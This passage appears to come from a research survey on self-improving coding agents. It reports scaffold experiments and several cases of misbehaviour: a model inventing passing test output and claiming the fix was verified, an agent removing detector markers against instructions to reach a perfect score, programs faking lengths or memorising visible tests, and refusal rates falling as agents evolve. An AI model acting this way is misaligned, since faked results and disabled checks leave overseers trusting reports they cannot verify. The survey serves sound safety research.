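Researchers who build such agents reply that a model cannot absorb some of what a scaffold provides, such as tools, parallel attempts and external memory. A model can predict what a test will print, but something outside it has to run the test. Likewise, a program has to start several attempts and compare them, and notes that outlast a conversation have to be stored outside the model. This is a good argument that agents will always need some scaffold, but a weaker argument for an elaborate one, because a capable model with a command line can write its own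 tools and notes.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Live-SWE-agent*. Their agent builds on mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a Bash tool. They changed the prompt to explain how to create tools as scripts, and added a message after every step that asks the model to reflect on its work so far and consider whether a new tool would help. They left the rest of the scaffold unchanged and ran no search beforehand.

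The agent wrote some general-purpose tools, including a file editor that warns when the text to be replaced isn't there. This warning is one of the safeguards that made `str_replace` useful, and the agent added it in the middle of a task. Other tools were specific to one problem. For example, while repairing library software, the agent wrote a program to display catalogue records stored in the binary MARC format.

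The table gives the scores on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Model | Bash only (%) | With self-made tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 |

These results support both sides. With only Bash, all of these newer models beat the Darwin Gödel Machine's best score of 50.0%. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest added 14.4 points, about four times as much as the tools did. But the tools helped all four models, and the benefit did not shrink as the models got stronger. The tools removed about 8% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 12% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Each gain alone could be chance, since every score has a standard error of about 2 points, but four gains in the same direction are more convincing.

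Xia and colleagues also compare Live-SWE-agent with the self-improving systems on the 60 tasks that Wang and colleagues used. It solved 65.0%, while the best of those systems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, solved 56.7%. Much of this lead probably comes from a better starting point. The self-improving systems started from an agent that solved 40.0% of the 60 tasks, while Live-SWE-agent started from mini-SWE-agent, which solved 59.8% of the full benchmark with GPT-5 mini. The comparison leaves out mini-SWE-agent's own score on the 60 tasks, which would have shown how much of the lead came from the starting point.

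Live-SWE-agent changes its scaffold faster than any of the archive systems, but it is further from recursive self-improvement. It makes tools for the current issue and has no archive to keep them for later ones. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "persistent change" for changes that affect later tasks.

The evidence from 2026 is also divided. In favour of scaffolds, the Mendel Gödel Machine's large gains on Polyglot partly carried over to SWE-bench Pro. Srikanth and colleagues found seven improvements to the scaffold even though their research agents ran on the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash, which they used because costlier models did no better on the same budget. Against scaffolds, Jwalapuram and colleagues found that a simple vote often beat automatically designed agents. Chen and colleagues also cite RRSI, a method for improving scaffolds without overfitting. With its safeguards removed,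 the search scored 92.8 on the tasks it used, the highest of any version, but averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the original scaffold.

Scaffolds therefore still matter in 2026, most clearly on long tasks where an agent must manage a budget and a growing history. For ordinary software repairs, a strong model with only a command line now achieves most of what it could with a more elaborate scaffold.

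### What AI laboratories report

The companies that train the largest models also describe their work as recursive self-improvement, or as approaching it, but they don't agree on what the term means. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any AI feedback that helps improve a model, while others count only AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously.

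Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. A chart in *RSI Is the New AGI* shows code output per person at eight times its earlier level. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the models improve.

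In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, the news site Decrypt reported. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's stronger position, according to Faridi (2026) in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*. The two statements are compatible if research is getting harder, because AI could then be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Checking this would require a comparison of progress with and without help from AI, which neither statement includes.

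All these reports concern whole research organizations, where many people change model weights, training data and computing hardware as well as scaffolds. The reports do not test agent archives, and a laboratory could speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to an archive.

Sakana AI connects the Darwin Gödel Machine more closely to recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 it opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in Tokyo and listed the system among the work it builds on. It wants methods that need few trials and modest computing power. In its plan, recursive self-improvement is a later stage in which agents write and test the code of their own foundation models. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not attempt this. The company reports that some self-modifications in its earlier systems passed benchmarks but then failed in deployment.

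## Which cases of gaming the measure were reported?

A change can pass a benchmark and fail later because it suits the benchmark's tasks better than other tasks. It can also game the measure, which means raising a score without achieving what the designers wanted to measure. Gödel Agent's calls to GPT-4o are a borderline case, since they did help it solve more problems. People often cite two incidents with the Darwin Gödel Machine as examples. In one, a language model invented the results of a test run. In the other, from a separate experiment, an agent disabled a check for invented results, and only this incident clearly fits the definition.

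### The invented test run

Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context grew very long and included all its earlier tool calls and their output, the model tended to write both the call and the output as ordinary text instead of calling the tool.

In the published example, the agent was working on the part of Django that opens a PostgreSQL command line. The model wrote a command to run the tests, but the command never ran. The model made up the output, in which six tests passed in 0.001 seconds. It then described what each test checked, said the tests were so fast because they only imitate the database program, and concluded that the problem was fixed and verified.

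Sakana AI adds that the invented log became part of the model's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests. It would then have little reason to keep looking for a bug.

Sakana AI lists the invented log among the cases in which the system "hacked its reward function". Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination and use the term "objective hacking" only for the second incident. Reward hacking requires a higher reward, and the invented log could not have produced one directly, because SWE-bench's hidden tests check the agent's code and not its reports. An untested repair is more likely to fail, so the invention probably lowered the agent's score within the Darwin Gödel Machine.

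A different reward might still be responsible. If Anthropic's training rewarded reports of success without always checking them, the model could have learned to make them. That would be reward hacking, but it would have happened before the Darwin Gödel Machine existed, and Zhang and colleagues don't test for it.

The details of the example support the paper's description. The invented output closely resembles real output, down to the heading "Error:" just above the list of passing tests. Django's test runner prints its results to the error stream, so the agent's real logs probably had the same heading. A model continuing a long series of similar logs would naturally reproduce that heading, whereas someone forging a log to persuade a reader would have no reason to include it.

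Counting how often the invented test runs include a failure would give better evidence. A model that has learned to claim success should almost always invent passing tests, while one that is continuing a familiar pattern should sometimes invent failed ones, since real runs sometimes fail. Comparing early and late agents on contexts of the same length would also help. If the late agents invented more test runs, selection might be favouring the habit. Zhang and colleagues report neither result.

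### An experiment to cure the fault

Zhang and colleagues then asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix the fault. They kept most settings from the main SWE-bench run, but ran 150 iterations instead of 80. They tested each agent on only three tasks, which they considered enough because an agent that invents tool calls on one task is likely to do so on others. They also replaced the score, so solving the tasks no longer counted.

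To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it really called a tool. A separate function searched the model's text for these markers. Only the code was supposed to write them, so a marker in the model's text meant the model was imitating a tool call, presumably after seeing real ones in its history.

Each task was worth up to 2 points. An agent earned the first point if the function found no invented call. It could earn the second, for using tools in every call to the model, only if it had earned the first. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

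The second-best agent, which the paper calls node 96, scored 1.67. If each point is all or nothing, three tasks can produce this average in only one way:

(2 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 5/3 ≈ 1.67

Node 96 therefore passed the check for invented calls on all three tasks. It lost its one point because, on one task, at least one call to the model didn't use a tool.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe node 96 as only a partial solution. Its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls, to make invented ones easier to recognize. It then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's text when no tool had run. Deletion keeps the false result out of the model's later context, but the model still invents the call. If the detector reads the text after the deletion, deletion could also remove the evidence it looks for. Zhang and colleagues judge that node 96 did not game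 the score, which is reasonable because the agent no longer acts on a false test result. However, it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the model had stopped inventing calls or the agent had become good at deleting them.

Node 114 earned a perfect 2.0, only two modifications away from the first agent. In the modification that produced it, the parent removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. In simplified form, the log of a tool call changed like this:

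```
before:  [tool marker] bash
         [input marker] run the tests
         [result marker] 6 passed

after:   tool_invocation:
           name:   bash
           input:  run the tests
           result: 6 passed
```

The new record holds the same information under ordinary names. A comment in the code describes the change as a move from text markers to a structured format. Because the log no longer contained markers, the model had none to copy when it invented a tool call, so the detector found nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that the underlying fault remained. They don't explain how node 114 still earned the second point, which should have required evidence of real tool calls.

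The score did not reveal the problem, since it was the highest possible. Sakana AI says the problem was easy to find because the archive keeps every code change. It probably also helped that node 114 had the top score, which made it an obvious agent to inspect. A similar edit in an agent with an average score might have attracted less attention.

### Did the agent mean to evade the detector?

Zhang and colleagues describe the change as "effectively bypassing" the detector, which leaves open whether it was intentional. Sakana AI uses the stronger word "sabotaging".

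There is some evidence for deliberate evasion. The agent was explicitly told to leave the markers alone, and the comment about text markers shows that the model knew it was replacing them. The edit was also thorough, removing the markers for the tool's name, input and result, and a fourth that labelled the model's response.

The same edit could also be a routine clean-up that selection happened to reward. Programmers often replace text labels with structured records, and the agent described the change openly in its own code. Logging was an obvious place to work, since node 96's lineage began there too. The agent could not see the checking functions while it modified itself, so it could not directly know that this change would disable the detector. Over 150 iterations, there are many chances for a careless edit to break a fragile check, and the agent then gets a perfect score whatever the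 reason for the edit.

The agent still had a clue about the hidden functions, though. It was told not to change certain markers, so it could infer that they mattered, and a capable model might guess why in an experiment about invented tool calls.

The idea could have come from either o1, which proposed the changes as in the main experiments, or Claude, which carried them out. If o1 proposed only structured logging, Claude may have dropped the markers by mistake. The case for evasion would be much stronger if the proposal included the fact that the markers were lowering the score. The paper prints the code change but not the proposal, so the published evidence shows that the system broke an instruction but not why.

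Zhang and colleagues also state that objective hacking happened more often when the agent could see the checking functions. If every case were an accident, seeing the functions should make little difference, so a higher rate would suggest that the models sometimes used information about the check to get past it. But the paper gives no counts, rates or number of runs compared. Even a large difference would be evidence only about runs with visible functions, and the functions were hidden in the run that produced node 114.

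### "No evidence of harmful or malicious behavior"

The researchers report in the paper's safety section that they found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the generated agents. This is consistent with both incidents if "harmful" means causing damage outside the experiment and "malicious" means intending to cause it. The agents ran in sandboxes, nobody deployed them, and the invented test run mainly misled the agent itself. Node 114 broke an instruction, but the evidence doesn't establish a motive.

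The statement is harder to defend if "harmful" is read more broadly. The markers were meant to catch an agent misreporting its own work. In ordinary use, an agent that disabled such a check would be dangerous whatever its intent, because people would trust test results that didn't exist. The safety section cites the hallucination experiment as an example of how self-improvement could make AI safer, but doesn't mention the removal of the markers, which is described in an appendix.

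Sakana AI describes both incidents in its main account. But it also writes that its reviews found changes "focused solely on improving coding capabilities", while the paper uses the word "primarily". "Solely" is wrong if the claim covers the experiment that produced node 114.

### Common mistakes in retelling the two cases

According to an online lesson titled *Darwin Godel Machine*, the system's SWE-bench score rose from 20% to 50%, and along the way it learned to remove its own detection markers "to raise scores". This account merges two experiments. The agent that solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks came from the main run, while node 114, which removed the markers, came from a later experiment that tried to stop agents from inventing tool calls. Removing the markers raised the score for not inventing tool calls, but it couldn't have raised the coding score, which doesn't depend on the agent's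 logs. The researchers, not the system, had added the markers for the later experiment.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the invented test run to the language model and its long context. The model's weights never changed, so the system did not learn this fault by modifying itself. A modified scaffold could still make the fault more common, for example by keeping more history in the context.

Sakana AI's summary can also give the impression that agents removed the markers repeatedly, because it refers to "some cases". The paper documents one.

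### Cases in later and related systems

*Hyperagents* calls "evaluation gaming" a risk but gives no example from its own runs. It notes that hiding the test tasks prevents agents from using them directly but doesn't stop agents from gaming the tasks that guide the search.

The clearest example of fooling an evaluator comes from a related system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs to solve problems but does not modify itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had invented a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In Python, for example, a class can define the number that `len()` returns for its objects, so it can give a scoring program that relies on a list's length whatever number scores best. As with node 114, the program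 changed the information that the evaluator relied on, but this change is much harder to explain as ordinary tidying.

An evaluator can also score work too highly without anyone tampering with it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a baseline that combines Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and keeps the evaluators fixed. This baseline produced a paper reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. A paper-writing agent could therefore score well with this reviewer without writing better papers.

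Four AI reviewers accepted very different shares of the papers by the baseline's own writing agent: 1%, 10%, 12% and 64%. The 64% came from the baseline's reviewer. Iacob and colleagues did not show the papers to human reviewers, so it is unknown which rate was most accurate. The results show that an agent could easily game the measure, but they don't show that the writing agent did so. The same weakness appeared in code review on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, where only the best reviewer rejected most of the patches that failed their tests.

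An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) estimated how often a higher score fails to bring a real improvement. It analysed thousands of attempts by coding agents, using three frontier models, to improve programs over many rounds. The agents saw one set of evaluations, and the researchers kept another set hidden for checking. On KernelBench, where agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimizations improved the visible score but not the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design contests, the figure was 46.8%.

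These percentages probably include a good deal besides cheating, since a program tuned on one set of cases may fail to improve on another because of ordinary overfitting. The study calls all of this reward hacking, which is reasonable if the concern is whether scores can be trusted, but the figures don't measure how often agents exploited a flaw in the evaluation.

The rate of reward hacking fell in AIDE², the self-rewriting research agent. Srikanth and colleagues had its agents speed up KernelBench programs, then placed the results inside the code that trains three kinds of neural network to see how much of the speed-up survived. They classified about 21 of 38 combinations of program and training code (55%) as reward hacking for the first agent, about 15 (39%) for the agent from step 47 and about 12 (32%) for the final agent. The human-built agent also had about 15 (39%).

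The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, especially because the search never used these tasks or selected for less reward hacking. But the sample is small, and combinations that share a program aren't fully independent. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three combinations, which could easily be luck. Srikanth and colleagues also don't know which rewrites lowered the rate.

A scaffold can also help a model cheat by giving it access to hidden tests. *CoHARL* (2026), which trains a model and rewrites its scaffold together, removes this access at the start and rejects any edits it detects that would restore it. An inspection of five accepted scaffolds found no access to hidden tests. In a separate trial, the check rejected six proposed edits that would have provided access. This trial shows that the check can recognize such edits, but it doesn't measure how often a search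 produces them.

Srikanth and colleagues describe one edit that improved an evaluation. In one task, the hidden scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The final AIDE² agent added a patch to prevent this, which it described as "a narrow, low-risk intervention". Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. The patch isn't gaming, because it makes the score more accurate. But it probably also raised the agent's score, since a solution that failed one case could now get credit for the others. Selection would have favoured the repair anyway, so the example doesn't show what the system would do about a fault that raised its score. Node 114's parent also changed how an evaluation worked and described the change as harmless, but its edit made the score wrong.

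## Why does selection by score reward gaming, and what reduces it?

A search can favour gaming even if no agent intends to cheat. A few modifications raise the score without improving the agent. The search selects by score alone, so it treats these the same as real improvements. It draws most parents from the high-scoring agents, and their children inherit whatever code raised the score.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each modification has a 1% chance of disabling a detector by accident. The run in which an agent removed the markers lasted 150 iterations. Over 150 modifications, the chance that at least one disables the detector is

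1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

Selection then favours the result. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for drawing parents, an agent that scores 60% has about six times the weight of one that scores 30%, if both have the same number of working children. It has that advantage whether the extra 30 points come from better code or from a broken check. (The formula excludes agents with a perfect score, so a cheat that reached 100% would leave no descendants, but one that reached 60% could leave many.)

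A false gain may also be easier to find than a real one. Removing the markers took one modification, while stopping a model from inventing tool calls may take several that work together. A more effective search doesn't solve this. When the score doesn't reflect the goal, such a search can raise the score faster without producing the intended behaviour, according to a theorem in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026).

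### A detector that depends on the agent

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector, but it relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote, so editing ordinary logging code was enough to stop it from working.

The sandbox could supply more independent evidence, because it runs the agent's commands and could keep its own record of them. A checking program could then look for test results in the model's text that match no recorded command, and changes to the agent's logging would not affect this check. The program would still have to recognize when the model claims to have run a test, which the model can word in many ways.

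Programs for graphics processors cause similar trouble, because they share hardware and settings with the evaluation. A candidate program can pick up correct answers that the reference program left in memory, or change a global setting for numerical precision. To guard against this, Tam and colleagues' system isolates the reference output, restores the settings before timing the reference program, and rejects code that alters the timer or the evaluation. Tam and colleagues also discourage cheating in their prompts, but don't rely on the prompts to prevent it.

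### What an archive does with a false gain

An archive can spread a false gain because children inherit their parent's code. Liu and colleagues warn that a bad self-edit can persist in descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine could amplify the error. It rates an agent by the pooled results of its descendants, so one branch of agents that game the test would also raise the estimates for all its ancestors.

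The archive also preserves agents that did not game the score. One of them, node 96, had reduced the invented tool calls, and researchers could still resume from it after node 114 reached the maximum score. AIDE² has less protection because it always continues from the best agent so far. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can make a worse agent the basis for all later edits. A gamed score would have the same effect.

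Keeping the honest version helps only if something besides the score can identify it. In one search described in *SpecBench*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a program that recognized the visible tests and looked up their stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search still had the genuine compiler, but it chose the lookup program for its higher visible score.

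### The ICLR study of false gains

The rates of 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, given earlier, come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues presented at ICLR's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement. Their agents improved other programs rather than themselves, but they used the same cycle of editing, scoring and selecting. In each run, a public score guided the agents for 100 steps. The researchers then checked the result with a private score that was closer to real use.

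KernelBench supplied 43 tasks, each a building block of a neural network. The public score was the speed-up of that block alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole model that contained it. ALE-Bench supplied ten contest problems, such as scheduling and packing. Their public score covered a few test cases, and their private score covered the full hidden set.

The study counts a single edit as reward hacking if it raises the public score but not the private one. For example, the edited program might skip calculating the gradients needed for training, or work only for the input sizes in the public test.

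The tests covered Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with three runs per task. Without countermeasures, rates on KernelBench ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude. On ALE-Bench the order of these two models reversed, with Claude lowest at 33.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex highest at 55.7%. A model's rate on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

The KernelBench reward hacking rates may be too high. If a block takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster, and ordinary variation in timing can hide that gain. A real improvement would then count as reward hacking.

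On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain widened during the search, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the real improvements and later ones increasingly exploit the score. But the gap would also widen if more tasks reached a public gain while the proportion of false gains stayed constant.

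The study tested one countermeasure, retrospection. The model reviews the search history, including code changes and scores, and judges whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it concludes that it is, later prompts include a warning. The five agent configurations differed only in when this review happened. The table shows the rate of reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviews the search | KernelBench (%) | ALE-Bench (%) |
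|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best public score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing each new best score lowered the rate by 19 points on KernelBench and raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. Some of these differences may come from variation between runs, especially with only ten ALE-Bench problems, because there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% don't. The weak results also fit the selection mechanism, since a warning can change what the model proposes but the search still favours the highest public score.

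Improving the score itself is a more direct remedy, though it doesn't always work either. *SpecBench* added visible tests that combine several features of a program, as its hidden tests do. On a database task, the gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many conflicting demands.

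### Does safety weaken as agents modify themselves?

A search can also damage something the score doesn't measure, such as an agent's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution". Two of their experiments kept the model's weights frozen, as the archive systems do.

In the first, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored lessons from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4% before it had stored any lessons, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The cause is uncertain. The agent had no stored text in the earlier test, so adding a long passage of any coding advice might have made the model less cautious. Testing the agent with randomly chosen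 lessons would have helped check this.

The second experiment used AFlow, the tree search over agent designs, to improve a workflow for short programming exercises. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful answers rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final workflow generated three answers and chose the best, which looked harmless. But the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and a detailed answer to a harmful request is often more dangerous.

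Repeated attempts alone may explain some of this. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of refusal, all three would refuse only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request usually agree more often than independent ones would, so this calculation overstates the effect. Still, the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine also makes up to three attempts and chooses between them, so a similar test of its refusals would be useful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did no dedicated safety audit of the Mendel Gödel Machine's agents.

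Safety can also fail suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past cases and ratings. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a related danger, in which an agent completes a task unsafely and saves the method as a reusable skill.

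Simple instructions helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its stored lessons as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety instruction in AFlow's choosing step raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had modified themselves with agents that had not, using three models and three parts of the agent that could change. The modified agents completed more tasks in eight of the nine combinations. They also had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 in the same number of attempts (24%) for the unmodified agents. The benchmark is designed to find situations in which pressure to satisfy users leads to unsafe behaviour, so these figures don't show how often self-modification causes harm in ordinary use.

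Changing the model's weights can have a similar effect. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%, after 500 steps of self-training. The pattern held for three model families and two training methods.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody has established how often safety declines when no attacker is involved. It recommends running the search on harmless material, testing every version with the same safety questions, and recording which versions the search rejected. Without the rejected versions, researchers can't tell whether selection caused a decline or the modifications would have caused it anyway. Decline isn't inevitable, since the rate of reward hacking fell along AIDE²'s lineage even though the search didn't select for a lower rate.

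### What each safeguard catches

Keeping the evaluation code out of the agent's reach prevents the crudest cheat, rewriting the tests or the score. It doesn't help if the evaluation relies on information that the agent supplies, as the marker detector did.

Hiding the checks makes a deliberate attack harder, but selection can still favor an agent that exploits a weakness without knowing about it. Suppose hiding the detector cuts the chance that a modification disables it from 1% to 0.1%. Over 150 modifications, the chance that at least one disables it falls from 78% to 14%, but over 1,500 modifications the chance is back to 78% even with the detector hidden.

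Held-out tasks catch gains that don't carry over to new work, and they exposed the false compiler at once. But they miss any fault the new tasks share with the old ones. Node 114 would probably have scored perfectly on new tasks too, because the same blinded detector would have checked them.

Held-out tasks also become a less reliable test once a search selects on them. AIDE²'s agents see only public scores, and the search chooses between agents by private grades. The agents can't optimize the private grades directly, but the search still picks the best of about a hundred agents, so the final comparison needed other benchmarks. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a gain on validation data is not enough evidence of improvement unless the range of programs the agent can reach stays limited relative to the amount of data. An agent that can write any Python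 program has no such limit in principle, although a run that tests only 80 agents can explore little of that range.

A language model can also read an agent's work and judge whether the agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files. A judge model caught clear cases very well, and held-out tests added little. Held-out tests revealed much more in *SpecBench*, probably because deliberate cheating was rare there and most failures came from features that didn't work together. But if the judge's verdict affects selection, agents can game it too.

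Sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do. For example, the Mendel Gödel Machine's agents have no network access and can't alter files on the host computer. An agent can still game its score inside a sandbox, but a strict sandbox can block improper sources of help. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reran SWE-bench Pro in a stricter setup designed to block such sources. The score fell by 14.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 Max and 20.7 for Composer 2.5, but by less than a point for the older Opus 4.6. A setup strict enough for one model may therefore be too loose for its successors.

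Human readers can catch faults that no test was designed to find, as they did with the removed markers. A recorded lineage also lets them identify every descendant of a bad edit and return to an earlier agent. *SafeEvolve* (2026) makes such records easier to use. It changes one component at a time, tests parent and child on the same tasks, and stores the evidence and the information needed to undo the change.

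However, reading takes time, and a harmful change can look innocent, as AFlow's workflow did. Evolved code also becomes harder to follow. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of AIDE²'s discovered agents contribute to their performance and which, if any, are unused leftovers.

### Oversight and speed

*Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit them. Its experiments used sandboxes, limits on computing resources and human oversight, and their logs were released, but the paper expects such safeguards to come under strain or become infeasible as systems grow more capable. It therefore describes safety as a balance between a system's benefits and how far people are willing to trust it without constant checking, rather than defining it only in terms of guarantees or complete understanding.

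To reduce gaming, they recommend varied evaluations that change from time to time, several measures, held-out tests and human oversight. Changing the evaluation helps because a trick that worked on the old test may no longer raise the score. They also point out that a system can amplify human biases without gaming anything. Their paper reviewer learns to predict what past reviewers accepted, so it also learns any unfair preferences those reviewers had.

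The hyperagents paper proposes letting future hyperagents change how the search selects and evaluates agents. The researchers had kept these parts fixed partly for safety, so this plan would remove a protection before anyone has shown what could replace it.

### Making safety part of the score

If selection ignores safety, one response is to reward safety as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine could develop better safeguards or become more transparent if its evaluation included those properties. They also consider building in written principles from the start, as in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges its own output against such principles. Getting the system to keep these principles would be difficult. One option they raise is to include a part of the system that can't be modified but can evaluate and halt the rest.

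A search can game a safety score too. The marker experiment was a small trial of selecting agents by such a score, and the agent that scored highest had stopped the detector from working. A gamed safety score may also be more dangerous than a gamed coding score, because people might relax their other checks.

How the score combines safety with performance also matters. With a simple average, an agent that gained ten points in coding and lost eight in safety would move ahead. A minimum safety standard would prevent that trade, but agents could still game the test for the standard. Another option is to keep some safety tests out of selection and use them only for monitoring. Those tests stay informative as long as researchers don't discard agents that fail them. Discarding those agents would also be selection on the test results, although it would happen much less often than selection by the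 search.

Iacob and colleagues let the evaluators improve along with the agents, but accept a new evaluator only after checking it against an independent ground truth. This works best where correct answers exist, such as whether a program passes its tests. To check an evaluator of honesty or caution, people would first have to supply reliable judgements. An unmodifiable overseer would need its own record of what the agent did. If it read logs written by the rest of the system, it would face the same problem as the marker detector.
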